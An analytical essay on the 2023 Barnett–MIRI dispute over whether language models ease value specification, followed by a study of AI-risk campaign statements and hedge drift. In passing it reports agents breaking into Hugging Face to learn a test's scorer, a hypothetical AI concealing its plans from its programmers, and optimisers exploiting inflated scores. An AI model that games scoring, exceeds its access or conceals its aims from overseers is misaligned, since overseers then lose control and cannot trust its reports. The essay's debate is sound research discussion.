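Researchers at MIRI did not claim that a superintelligence would fail to understand human values, so language models could not refute that claim. They did write that it would be hard to obtain a usable account of what people value, and language models have made at least part of that job easier than the researchers suggested. MIRI's main claim now is that an AI can understand human values without being motivated by them. This claim was in print long before the models arrived, so it was not invented to escape the evidence. However, several of MIRI's best-known examples made the difficulty of obtaining an account of human values look like the main problem.

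The dispute intensified in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4, a language model that gave sensible answers to ethical questions and usually did what its users meant. People began to ask whether Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger should now expect alignment to be easier, and Matthew Barnett (2023) argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that they probably should. In a separate comment, Barnett, who had joined the alignment discussions on LessWrong in 2019, complained that some people there had forgotten what they once thought the problem was, or were playing down their earlier view to make the field's record look better.

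### Three claims about human values

Three claims in this dispute sound alike:

1. An AI will not understand what people value (the understanding claim).
2. Nobody will be able to obtain a usable function that ranks outcomes as people would (the specification claim).
3. An AI will not be motivated by what people value, even if it understands it (the motivation claim).

Barnett attributes the specification and motivation claims to MIRI. He says explicitly that he does not attribute the understanding claim to MIRI, and in a note at the top of his post he asks readers to remember that if they remember nothing else.

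A machine could understand exactly what people value and still lie about it or say nothing. Value specification gives people access to that knowledge. It means writing down or extracting a function that ranks outcomes as humans would, so that people can give it an outcome and read off the value. In principle, they could then connect the function to a program that searches for the highest-value outcome. Barnett thought GPT-4 was well on the way to being such a function, because anyone could describe an outcome to it and get a verdict nearly as good as an average person's. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about the outcomes it ranked.

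### What MIRI had written

Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* describes a device that grants wishes literally. Someone whose mother is trapped in a burning building wishes for her to be further from its centre, which the device can achieve by throwing her out. The wish left out her life, her health and much else. Yudkowsky writes that a finite message could describe all the judgements a person would make, but not a short one. Barnett thinks the problem is how to get these judgements from an ordinary person's head into the wish. If he is right, a machine that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person supplies most of what the wish lacked.

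Yudkowsky replied that he had instead meant that complexity matters because a large, intricate thing is harder to get into an AI's preferences than a single bit of information. The passage allows either reading. Bensinger pointed out that Yudkowsky reused the example in a 2011 paper, where he said the issue was the agent's "utility function". This supports Yudkowsky's account, but Barnett's claim also concerns a utility function, which he says MIRI found hard to specify.

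In a 2016 talk, Yudkowsky told a story about programmers who build an AI to produce smiles. At first it makes people happy. After an upgrade, it asks whether it may inject people with heroin, and the programmers add a penalty for giving drugs. After another upgrade, it plans to alter people's brains so that they make their own opiates. By then it can predict that the programmers would object and change its goal, so it keeps its behaviour reassuring. Barnett cites the story because Yudkowsky used programmers who chose a bad objective to explain why alignment is hard. Bensinger cites it because the machine holds conversations in English and works out what the programmers want. Both are right about the story. It rules out the understanding claim and illustrates the other two.

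Soares's 2016 paper on value learning contains the clearest statement on each side. Barnett quotes the sentence "Safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be no easy task." Bensinger quotes the abstract's claim that even a machine that could understand its designers' intentions "would not necessarily act as intended". The paper compares such a machine to people who know what evolution "designed" sex for and use contraception anyway.

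Bensinger also restored the context of Barnett's quotation. He read the paper as describing a programmer who looks inside an AI, finds the part that represents a human's preferences and connects it to the AI's own goals. The connection has to keep working as the AI's model of the world changes. In the paper's example, programmers want an AI to make diamonds, so they give it a tool that finds carbon atoms in its model of the world. The AI then learns nuclear physics and starts to model the world as protons, neutrons and electrons. The tool no longer finds any carbon, and the AI becomes indifferent between almost all outcomes. A chatbot that answers moral questions well does nothing to solve this problem, so the quotation supports Barnett less than it seems to out of context.

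Barnett's best evidence is a 2017 talk in which Soares used the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" for a fictional depiction of AI. The first difficulty he named was that Mickey's objective left out other things Mickey cared about. Later, as Barnett quotes him, Soares said the critical work was mostly in designing a good process for learning values and in connecting the maximising part of the machine to the objective that process produces. These correspond closely to the specification and motivation claims, and Soares presented both as serious work.

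Bensinger answered that the broom was never supposed to be bad at English. He said the example was about how hard it is to turn even a small task into a ranking of outcomes that a machine can safely maximise. He may be right about what Soares intended, but the difficulty he describes is still one of specifying an objective. Bensinger took the confusion as evidence that the cauldron example "might not be very useful".

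MIRI did not expect anyone to write out human values by hand. In its technical agenda, it says that programming a rule to recognise cats is implausibly difficult, but that a system can learn to recognise them from examples. It proposes that systems learn human intentions in a similar way. Barnett concludes that the complexity of human values shows only that an AI has to learn them, and so tells us little about whether alignment is hard. That seems right about complexity alone, but MIRI also writes in the agenda that an intelligent system must "somehow be deliberately constructed to pursue" the intended goals.

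In the discussion under his post, Barnett added a page from Arbital, a website where Yudkowsky explained his ideas. The page describes an ideal function that would take a complete physical description of the universe and return its true value, and says this "probably solves the whole problem". It adds that, as of 2017, every formal proposal for a related kind of function had failed immediately. The page makes it hard to maintain that specification was a side issue. But the function it describes would have to value any arrangement of matter correctly, while GPT-4 only gives opinions about situations described in words.

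### The replies from Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger

Yudkowsky wrote that he had never thought, since 1996, that a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people would approve of. He distinguished getting something into an AI's predictions from getting it into its preferences, and said MIRI was "always in every instance" talking about preferences. He compared better predictions to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. The machine would need bearings, but better ones are no reason to expect it to work.

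Barnett complained that Yudkowsky had answered a claim Barnett had explicitly disowned, and charitably guessed that Yudkowsky was replying to a stock character who kept making the same bad argument. The complaint is fair for much of the reply. But the ball-bearing comparison also addresses the specification claim, because it implies that even a usable ranking of outcomes would leave the hard part undone.

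Soares's reply addressed specification more directly. He said the problem had long been to specify values in a way that withstands powerful optimisation, and that answering ethical questions to people's satisfaction falls well short of this. For example, a function might agree with human judgement except that it gives one plan in 1,000 a wildly inflated score. A program that compares ten plans would have about a 1 per cent chance of finding an inflated one, but a program that compares 10,000 would almost certainly find several and choose one of them, because they have the highest scores. A function can therefore be as reliable as a sensible person in conversation and still be dangerous to optimise.

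Barnett had anticipated a demand for better-than-human judgement and called it unreasonable. He quoted Yudkowsky, who had said he was not asking for perfect alignment, only for an AI that doesn't kill everyone. Soares said that he wasn't asking for an inhumanly good ethicist either. He argued that people's approval or disapproval of described dilemmas doesn't contain the information needed to determine their values. Barnett and Soares still disagree about how much accuracy survival requires, and GPT-4's answers to ordinary questions can't settle that disagreement.

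Soares also denied that specification had ever been most of the problem. In *What I mean by “alignment is in large part about making cognition aimable at all”*, he says he has long considered the "lion's share" of the problem to be pointing powerful cognition at any target at all. He told Barnett that choosing something worth optimising was less than a fifth of the problem. If he always weighted the two this way, even a complete solution to specification should raise his hopes only modestly.

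In the same post, Soares denies that a practical AI must have a neat "goal slot" for an objective. His 2017 talk had used a simplified picture with such a slot, in which a maximising process was attached to an objective function. In that picture, obtaining the function is a large step, because developers then only have to plug it in. Modern language models have made such a function easier to obtain, but they are networks produced by training, and nobody knows where in them to plug it in. Developers can use a function that judges outcomes well to reward or penalise a system during training, but they can't be sure what goals the system will acquire as a result.

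Bensinger replied to Barnett's quotations one by one, because he thought it would be less convincing for Yudkowsky and Soares just to restate their past beliefs. He also made the most concessions. He called the phrase "value specification" confusingly vague and said MIRI's use of it had probably been needlessly confusing. MIRI had reluctantly adopted the phrase in 2014 for the part of alignment that would remain if someone could reliably get an AI to maximise diamonds, a part he described as "smallish but nontrivial". He said that he had posted his 2013 essay on the genie that knows but doesn't care before he worked at MIRI, and that some of its points now seemed false or confusingly written. He agreed with Barnett that the genie in the essay cares too much about the objective its makers gave it.

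After Barnett explained the difference between an AI that understands values and a function that people can query, Bensinger thanked him for a "helpful clarification". He still didn't think MIRI had ever considered such a function an important part of alignment. This is hard to reconcile with the Arbital page, or with the two kinds of critical work in Soares's talk, unless "an important part" means something like "most".

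Bensinger had a better argument about what the function would add. An AI could already consult an actual human, he said, so what problem would consulting another AI solve? *What is ambitious value learning?* gives this some support from outside MIRI. It describes the specification problem as defining the behaviour people would want from an AI, and it allows solutions that assume a human can be asked unlimited questions. If the problem was still open even with that assumption, solving it required more than access to human-level answers. Barnett thought having the function in a computer was considerably more valuable than access to a human. Another commenter explained that a person on the telephone would be slow and lack context, whereas a language model can be part of the machine's own thinking.

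### Surprise about early language ability

Bensinger also conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted that AI would handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early, for instance before it matched people in general scientific ability. He said this changed some of their models of AI, but not their views on alignment. He argued that it would matter for alignment only if it contradicted an old belief that alignment looked hard largely because machines were bad at language, and he challenged critics to find anyone at MIRI saying so.

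Barnett proposed a different connection, in which specifying values would be hard if machines came to understand language only just before they became dangerous, because nobody would have time to use that understanding to help with alignment. Bensinger's 2015 dilemma for Davis relied on the same timing, since it assumed that a machine able to understand moral instructions would already be too capable to trust without good reason. GPT-4 understood such instructions while far too weak to take over anything, which weakens the dilemma considerably. This seems to be the strongest argument that MIRI should have become somewhat more hopeful, and it doesn't require anyone to have believed the understanding claim.

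There is little textual evidence about when Yudkowsky expected AI to understand language. In 2010, someone wrote that controlling the Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English", and Yudkowsky answered, "Well said." Barnett took this as some support for the view that Yudkowsky expected language understanding to come late. Another commenter pointed out that, in context, the remark meant only that the two achievements would come within a few decades of each other, and that this could still prove correct.

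Christiano, who also took AI risk seriously, agreed with part of the complaint and remembered the timing much as Barnett did. He wrote that Yudkowsky apparently hadn't expected AI systems even to talk before they became dangerously misaligned, and he was somewhat frustrated that Yudkowsky hadn't acknowledged how much 2023 differed from what he had written. Christiano himself had expected AI to predict human approval well before it was dangerous.

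Language ability also has at least one direct use for safety. A commenter suggested making a system think out loud in text, so that people can read its reasoning. Bensinger replied that MIRI had been interested in such work but did not think it solved a major part of the problem. In a further reply, MIRI's side agreed that language models were a small reason for hope, but considered the rise of deep learning a much larger reason for worry because it produces systems whose inner workings nobody can see.

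### Where the misspecified-goal argument was found

Barnett's opponents asked for a text in which MIRI made the mistaken argument, but people may have learned it from conversations. Years before GPT-4, Rohin Shah discussed what he called the misspecified-goal argument, that an AI with even a slightly wrong goal will work against people. When someone asked whose argument this was, Shah said he had looked briefly for a good citation and not found one, but had often talked with people who seemed to believe it. He assumed by default that it was the main reason for worry among people who shared MIRI's outlook but did not work there, though he wasn't sure about MIRI's employees.

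One researcher's impression of his conversations is weak evidence, but it predates the dispute and comes from someone with nothing to gain in it. It also explains how both sides could sincerely remember the past differently. MIRI's staff could have held a more careful argument, as they say, while a simpler one was common around them, as Barnett says. Shah accepted that the simpler argument worked if the AI had goals, so he was not attacking it.

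Shah later said that when he himself joined the field in late 2017, he thought of the problem as constructing a utility function for an AI to optimise, a view he now considers clearly wrong. He also warned against reading too much into papers written for machine-learning conferences, because reviewers would object if researchers stated their real reasons. He had heard second-hand of a reviewer who found a paper technically solid but wanted to reject it because it was motivated by a technology the reviewer didn't believe in. Published papers are therefore an imperfect record of what researchers thought. This weakens the evidence Barnett quotes from papers, and it equally weakens any argument that a belief missing from the papers can't have existed.

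At least one writer explicitly denied that language would provide a short cut. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's “Research Agenda v0.9”* rejects the idea of "cheating" a solution to many problems of value learning by training an AI on sensory data together with human text, then using the text to activate the concepts people want. It argues that, with enough resources, an AI trained purely to predict will be under pressure to model people at a level closer to biology, below the one at which values appear. This comes close to the specification claim, but it concerns the limit of very large resources, which GPT-4 had not reached, and it doesn't represent MIRI's position.

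### Whether anyone moved the target

The accusation of moving the target fails for the motivation claim. Soares's abstract and MIRI's technical agenda both say that understanding isn't enough, and both predate GPT-4. The specification claim is harder to judge. Barnett seems correct that MIRI did not think motivation was the only hard part, and Yudkowsky's "always in every instance" is too strong given the 2017 talk. The change was mostly in emphasis. The subject used to be introduced with an example about a broom with a badly written objective, but in the 2023 discussion Soares and Bensinger described choosing the right objective as the smaller part of the problem.

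Barnett also changed his argument, but he did so openly. A year later, he wrote that he had been careless with his language and that replying in MIRI's own terms had been a mistake, and he told readers that his new claim was not identical to the old one. He now claims that people theorising about AI safety around 2015, particularly on LessWrong, commonly believed that a general AI would receive a specific goal and follow it rigidly, however badly this served its makers. He says that current language models usually don't behave like this. The new claim is easier to defend because it covers a loose community instead of three named people.

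Later readers of Barnett's post were also divided. One, who said he had changed his mind, recalled that in 2007 "we" thought only a superintelligence could safely extract human values into a convenient form, and that it would kill everyone first. He thought much of the early commentary had been defensive and had attacked Barnett for claims he did not make. Another considered the post extremely important but blamed its confrontational tone for the lack of progress. A third argued that someone who has just read an old essay may know what it says better than its author, who is remembering it from a decade or more ago. That principle is useful for deciding what the essay says, but less useful for deciding what Yudkowsky believed, because his testimony and other papers are also evidence of that.

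### Later models and the three claims

By 2026, the claim about understanding needed no further evidence. On specification, Barnett had predicted that near-future systems would not fail dramatically at tasks like filling a cauldron. He has mostly been right about everyday requests. Companies now give AI agents software tasks that last for hours, which would be impractical if the agents regularly took instructions as literally as Mickey's broom did. This is evidence against the view that AI would lack such common sense until it became superintelligent. It is much weaker evidence about whether people can specify a function that a far more capable system could safely maximise.

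Unauthorised actions are evidence mainly about a system's motivation. The evaluation organisation METR reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test, apparently mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked. A system that can explain why a break-in is wrong may still carry one out, so good answers about values don't guarantee good behaviour. But an incident like this doesn't show what caused it. Training may have rewarded high scores too generously, which would be a failure of specification, or the developers may have rewarded the right things and the agents learned to want something else.

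Good behaviour is also ambiguous. Several people in the 2023 discussion asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 merely predicted human preferences without sharing them, since a language model's predictions are also its actions. One of MIRI's defenders granted that current models care about people's preferences in some sense, but for him the question was whether they would still care as they became more powerful, without competing concerns and without relying on filters to stop users from talking them out of their rules.

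Another participant explained why motivation might be harder to train than understanding. A false belief about people causes errors in other predictions, so training tends to correct it, whereas a wrong goal need not cause any errors. A critic replied that developers control the training and can penalise bad conduct as directly as false statements. The defender answered that a system with some unrelated goal will earn the same rewards as one that wants to behave well, if it believes that behaving well serves its goal. The critic gives a good reason to expect models to behave well, but the defender gives a reason not to infer their goals from that behaviour. To choose between them, researchers would need evidence about how models act when they think nobody is checking, or a way to read goals from the network itself.

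The motivation claim has also become more specific since Yudkowsky and Soares published their book. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* describes a worry about strange, inhuman drives that happen to produce well-rewarded behaviour in training but lead to catastrophe in more powerful systems or unfamiliar situations. The essay says this worry "has real force" but finds it less worrying than Yudkowsky does. In *Max Harms's Shortform*, Harms defends the book but agrees that the sheer number of possible values is a poor argument by itself, and says it also needs the premise that developers can apply only weak pressure towards aligned goals. Unlike claims about what MIRI meant in 2007, this premise can be tested. It will look less plausible if unauthorised actions become rarer as models grow more capable, including where the models have no reason to think anyone is watching.

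## Do campaigns win agreement on a modest claim and use it for a stronger one?

Sometimes they do, but the people who overstate an agreement often didn't draft it. Yudkowsky and Soares openly make the boldest claim. The clearest overstatements come from a campaign's president, a news report and people quoting a text for their own purposes. Campaigners can also defend many of their demands with the modest claim alone. A long worldwide ban is harder to defend that way, because justifying it requires either a high probability of catastrophe or further assumptions about what is at stake.

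### Four public texts

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement on AI risk. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) reports that the signatories agreed that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They included the prominent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. This commits them to the serious-chance claim, since a negligible risk would not be a global priority, but not to any policy. The organisers also described modest aims. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes a preamble about wanting to "open up discussion", and in *Statement on AI Extinction* the organisers hoped to bring the risk further into the Overton window, the range of ideas considered respectable in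 political discussion.

The press release had a bolder headline, "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War". The signatories had compared the priority the problems deserve, not the risks themselves. Someone might give two problems equal priority because one is less likely but much worse.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares apply the near-certainty claim to any group anywhere that builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding. They want a worldwide halt, and that goal was public before the book came out. MIRI's communications strategy for 2024 said its objective was to persuade major powers to "shut down the development of frontier AI systems worldwide". MacAskill, as quoted in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, had GPT-5 Pro summarise both what the book argues and what readers would think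 it argues. An AI's guess about readers is poor evidence of what they thought, but the two summaries are very similar, and both include a call for a global halt backed by action against rogue data centres. The book's claim is already so strong that even a careless reader has little room to exaggerate it.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, another campaigning non-profit, released its Superintelligence Statement. Its signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports the project. The launch announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026; the institute's website now dates it March 2026), lists Hinton and Bengio alongside Prince Harry, the right-wing broadcaster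 Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. The institute later counted almost 65,000 signatures.

The statement calls for a strong policy but makes a fairly modest claim about danger. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed it, reproduces its preamble in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. The preamble lists concerns ranging from economic obsolescence and loss of freedom to "potential human extinction". A person could sign it out of worry about jobs and liberty, without thinking extinction at all likely.

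The fourth text is "Pacing the Frontier", a letter that employees of the leading AI companies published in July 2026. Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, gives the full wording and counts 1,224 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories see "a real risk" that AI development will accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the systems. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They don't mention extinction, and they don't ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories and said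 "they don't want a pause".

| Text | Who put their names to it | Claim about the danger | Action requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction statement (2023) | AI researchers and company heads | Serious chance of extinction | Treat the risk as a global priority |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) | Yudkowsky and Soares | Near-certain extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods | Halt development worldwide |
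| Superintelligence Statement (2025) | Researchers, public figures and members of the public | Serious concerns, with extinction as one possibility | Prohibit superintelligence until two conditions hold |
| Pacing letter (2026) | Employees of AI companies | A real risk of losing control | Develop tools for a possible slowdown |

The demands do not rise steadily over time. The pacing letter is much milder than the Superintelligence Statement from nine months earlier, though different people organised the two.

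### Dean Ball's objection

The best-known accusation against the Superintelligence Statement came from Dean Ball, the lead writer of the White House's AI Action Plan. In an interview with Wiblin, Ball put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80 to 90 per cent, but he thought most proposals for governing it were premature.

The LessWrong writer Raemon quotes Ball's objection in the 2025 post *Mottes and Baileys in AI discourse*. Ball called the statement a "prelude" to demanding that global institutions hold an "exclusive monopoly over the technology". He said there was no consensus for such a monopoly, so the campaign was creating "a false appearance of consensus" for a radical and dangerous policy.

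This combines two complaints. The first is that campaigners will cite the signatures in support of something the signatories never agreed to, which would be a motte-and-bailey. The second is that a prohibition can't work without a global monopoly, which is an objection to the policy and could be correct even if every campaigner were candid.

Supporters mostly answered the complaint about the policy. Zvi reports that Scott Alexander defended making a vague statement of values first and working out plans afterwards. Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's president, said that people had rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that restrictions on child labour are far easier to implement. This is a good reply, because a country can protect its own children whatever its neighbours do, whereas a superintelligence built abroad would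 endanger everyone. Supporters of a prohibition therefore need some account of how to enforce it internationally, though Ball did not show that they were hiding one.

The signatories don't agree on what they signed. In Hardin's announcement, Russell says the statement is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, calls it a "short, unequivocal call for a global ban". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* describes the signatories as a coalition for a moratorium. Russell can point to the statement's conditions for lifting the prohibition. Governments similarly keep new medicines off the market until somebody shows that they are safe. Still, most people would call the prohibition a ban while it lasts. The disagreement supports Ball's worry that agreement on a sentence can look like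 agreement on a policy, though none of the three readings includes a global monopoly.

Ball said he would have stayed silent if the signatories had written "we shouldn't do this ever". He objected to the condition about proving safety because he couldn't see how existing research would continue under it. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed, because he imagined that the drafters had added the condition to win over people like Ball.

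Tegmark overstated the public's agreement. In the institute's poll, 64 per cent of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5 per cent supported the status quo of unregulated development. In the same announcement, Tegmark said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have subtracted the 5 per cent from 100. But that remainder would also cover people who want more regulation or have no opinion, and they may not object to a race.

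### The commenter's two claims

A LessWrong commenter made a more general accusation. The commenter accepts the weak claim that advanced AI could be dangerous, but says it needs little evidence and is equally true of extraterrestrials or large-scale human cloning. The commenter disputes the stronger claim that doom is likely, which they say needs much more evidence.

The distinction between saying that AI "could" be dangerous and saying that doom is likely is useful, but it leaves out the claim that there is a serious chance of doom. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent is saying far more than the first and much less than the second. Their estimate needs supporting evidence of a kind that nobody has for an alien invasion. A critic who recognises only two claims will suspect a retreat whenever such a person declines to defend the stronger one, even if that person has always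 held the same view.

### Hedge drift

Raemon's post quotes at length from Stefan Schubert's essay on hedge drift. In hedge drift, the originator of a claim includes the proper caveats but people who repeat it gradually drop them, so a bolder version can spread without anyone changing position. Schubert's main example is research in messy fields such as psychology, which journalists and even other scientists often report without its qualifications.

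Schubert suspects that some people want their caveats to disappear, because they can then get the benefit of the bold version while they "sit safe in the motte". This is harder to detect than switching back and forth between the modest and bold claims. He argues that even people who don't intend their caveats to disappear have some obligation to prevent it if they expect it and could easily do so.

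The signatories of the pacing letter said the world "may need the option" to buy time. A day later, CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reported, without that caveat, that they had urged the government "to slow the pace of artificial intelligence development". The next sentence described the request correctly, but many people read only a headline and an opening line.

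Two weeks after the letter, US senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Sanders (2026) told them that their own top scientists had called for a safety mechanism, "a pause button", and then demanded that the companies pause AI development. His paraphrase is defensible, since tools for pacing AI would presumably include a way to pause it, and he never says that the scientists wanted an immediate pause. But the scientists had asked for someone to build these tools, and a reader who knew only his letter could easily think that they also supported his demand for a pause.

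By September, the state legislators behind three AI safety laws were using the same vocabulary to make a stronger claim. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they say that coordinated pacing is probably the only thing that can prevent a catastrophe. This may not be drift, because the legislators give their own reasons, including recent incidents in which AI agents went out of control, and they were free to reach a stronger conclusion than the employees had.

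Opponents also drop caveats. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the Superintelligence Statement a "Stop AI" letter. Zvi complains that critics have used an earlier letter, the Future of Life Institute's March 2023 call for a six-month pause, to mock anyone who says advanced AI might be dangerous, as though they had all wanted that pause. Zvi himself had declined to sign the letter.

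Anthropic seems to have had the same trouble in June 2026, judging by the title of a LessWrong post, *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI*. A commenter there pointed out that someone who expects AI to turn out well, given sensible precautions, may want the option of a future pause as one of those precautions, yet regard a pause now as a catastrophic waste. Counting this person as a supporter of pausing gets their view almost exactly backwards.

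### Accusations about motive

Nicolas Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch, a group that scrutinises automated decision-making, argues in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (2026) that companies benefit from the dramatic claim. He says tobacco companies cast doubt on present harms, whereas AI executives draw attention to future ones. He notes that in 2023, while politicians were working on laws about discrimination and deepfakes, Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium and then did not observe it. In September 2023 the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the words of the extinction statement and, seconds later, praised the industry's voluntary rules.

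The von der Leyen example shows that a text that proposes no policy can be used to support a weak policy as well as a strong one. There is less evidence about motive. An executive may sincerely want everyone to stop and still see no point in stopping alone. The Center for AI Safety's press release also said it was "crucial" to address the harms AI was already causing, which would be odd if the aim were to distract people from them. Kayser-Bril himself doubts that the executives planned any of this together.

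Similar accusations multiplied in autumn 2026, when Amodei called for the industry to slow down. In The Tribune's *Is Amodei’s call for an AI pause self-serving*, a commentator welcomed the appeal but suspected it was an attempt to pre-empt regulation. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) reported claims on Twitter that people who warn about AI are running a bought-and-paid-for campaign. Johnston, who runs an AI watchdog group, thinks industry insiders and political groups are promoting those claims for their own reasons.

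Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replied that company leaders had given the same warnings before they had companies, and that independent experts share their concern. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half gave at least a 10 per cent chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. This is strong evidence that companies did not invent the worry, but it doesn't answer The Tribune's complaint, because a person can sincerely fear AI and still propose rules that suit their employer. The survey also supports the serious-chance claim but doesn't show that most researchers accept the default claim.

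### Naming the stronger aim

Raemon thinks extinction is a real danger and wants politics to change a great deal, but grants that Ball's worry is reasonable. He says MIRI's staff are careful with their wording "on a good day" and usually state their strong aim openly, including a willingness to go to war over illegal data centres. Other groups have not always been so clear. He asks people who promote simple statements to acknowledge the danger of drift and make some effort to resist it. In return, he asks critics to allow them some slack, though not an infinite amount.

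Raemon uses the terms unusually, because his motte is the central sentence of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, one of the hardest claims in the debate to defend. His bailey is a vast and opaque regulatory apparatus that stifles progress and may not even prevent the catastrophe. So he is asking which policies people will end up supporting after they accept the sentence. MIRI answers much of this question for its own campaign by saying openly that it wants a worldwide halt.

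A commenter under the post defends "some mild motte-and-bailey" as strategy. On television, the commenter would present together the messages that many admired people agree nobody should build superintelligence and that a rogue superintelligence might kill everyone. The commenter thinks it would usually be a mistake to spend the audience's attention on explaining that not all of those people accept the second message, but would not falsely claim that they do.

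Each message would be true, but the commenter is relying on viewers to draw a false conclusion from the pair. This is close to what Ball accused the campaign of doing. It is also risky for the campaign, because people who signed for other reasons may find out how it is using their names and refuse to sign again. Another commenter, who thinks extinction unlikely, pointed out that clear argument would help whichever side is right. Campaigners who believe the evidence favours them should therefore expect to lose less by being candid than the first commenter expects.

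Soares made the opposite complaint about the pacing letter, that it claimed too little, in a clause-by-clause criticism that Zvi quotes. The letter opens by saying that a better future is "not guaranteed", but Soares says that experts actually disagree over whether AI has a 2 to 20 per cent or a 90-plus per cent chance of destroying civilisation, and that officials would close a bridge at once if its engineers disagreed like this. He also thinks readers will take the phrase "address emerging risks" to mean models breaking into other companies' computers, while signatories can take it to mean machines replacing humanity.

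Zvi agrees that the phrase is "maximally ambiguous on purpose", and supports it because a demand to be able to "stop" would have lost many signatures. The signatories' comments show how much disagreement the wording covers. One OpenAI employee is "not in favor of stopping", while another wants the ability to impose an indefinite ban. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Zvi quotes Drake Thomas of Anthropic, who gives roughly a 40 per cent chance of an outcome about as bad as extinction. Ball, who had joined OpenAI and signed the letter, says most signatories he knows want only a temporary slowdown, to a rate still faster than today's.

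The signatory list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) had 1,134 entries on the day of publication, 267 of them anonymous. Only 70 people had left a comment. The list is good evidence of support for preparing a slowdown, but it doesn't show how many signatories accept the default claim.

### When a small probability is enough

Campaigners don't need to conceal a stronger claim if the modest one already justifies what they want. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, calls the stakes of overregulation "minuscule" compared with those of underregulation. If she is right, the serious-chance claim is enough to justify regulation, and campaigners who fall back on it when challenged are not giving up anything their case depends on.

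Whether she is right depends on the policy. Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe without the policy, *r* the share of that chance the policy removes, *L* the loss from a catastrophe and *C* the cost of the policy. The policy is worth its cost if

*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*.

The numbers below are invented for illustration. A catastrophe is a loss of 100 units, which stands for everything at stake for people now alive. Research and testing carry a loss of 0.01 units and remove 10 per cent of the risk. A temporary international slowdown carries a loss of 1 unit and removes 25 per cent. A long worldwide ban removes 50 per cent but carries a loss of 20 units, because people would miss decades of benefits and might have to accept a very powerful enforcer. The table gives each policy's net benefit.

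| Policy | *p* = 1% | *p* = 10% | *p* = 95% | Worth its cost above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research and testing | +0.09 | +0.99 | +9.49 | 0.1% |
| Temporary slowdown | −0.75 | +1.50 | +22.75 | 4% |
| Long worldwide ban | −19.50 | −15.00 | +27.50 | 40% |

On these assumptions, a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe justifies research but not a slowdown, and a 10 per cent chance justifies both. The ban needs a chance above 40 per cent to be justified at all, and a chance above 76 per cent to be better than the slowdown, which costs much less. A person who defends the ban with these figures therefore can't respond to a challenge by claiming only a 10 per cent chance.

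This supports the signatories of the extinction statement and the pacing letter, because a priority and a set of tools would require fairly little sacrifice. The Superintelligence Statement is harder to judge, since it doesn't specify how long the prohibition might last or who would enforce it. A short prohibition on something nobody can yet build might require very little sacrifice.

A campaigner can also argue that a catastrophe would be worse, rather than more likely. If counting future generations raises the harm from a catastrophe to 10,000 units, the ban is justified at any chance above 0.4 per cent. But a ban that was never lifted would also deprive future generations of AI's benefits, so counting them could increase the harm from the ban too. Grace thinks people are unlikely to leave AI development stopped for an extremely long time. Ball fears a global monopoly, which would raise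 the harm from the ban far above 20 units. They could agree on the chance of extinction and still disagree about the ban. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* likewise says the hard questions are whether restraint is feasible and desirable in practice.

In a position paper, AlgorithmWatch objects to this style of reasoning, arguing that it mimics the rigour of mathematics in moral and political arguments. AlgorithmWatch also complains that people start by assuming superintelligence has "some degree of probability" and end up treating it as a given. Both criticisms have some force. Nobody knows these quantities, and if the stakes are large enough, the formula will justify almost any policy at almost any probability. The formula is still useful for showing which assumption supports a policy, and a campaigner who relies on enormous stakes should say so.

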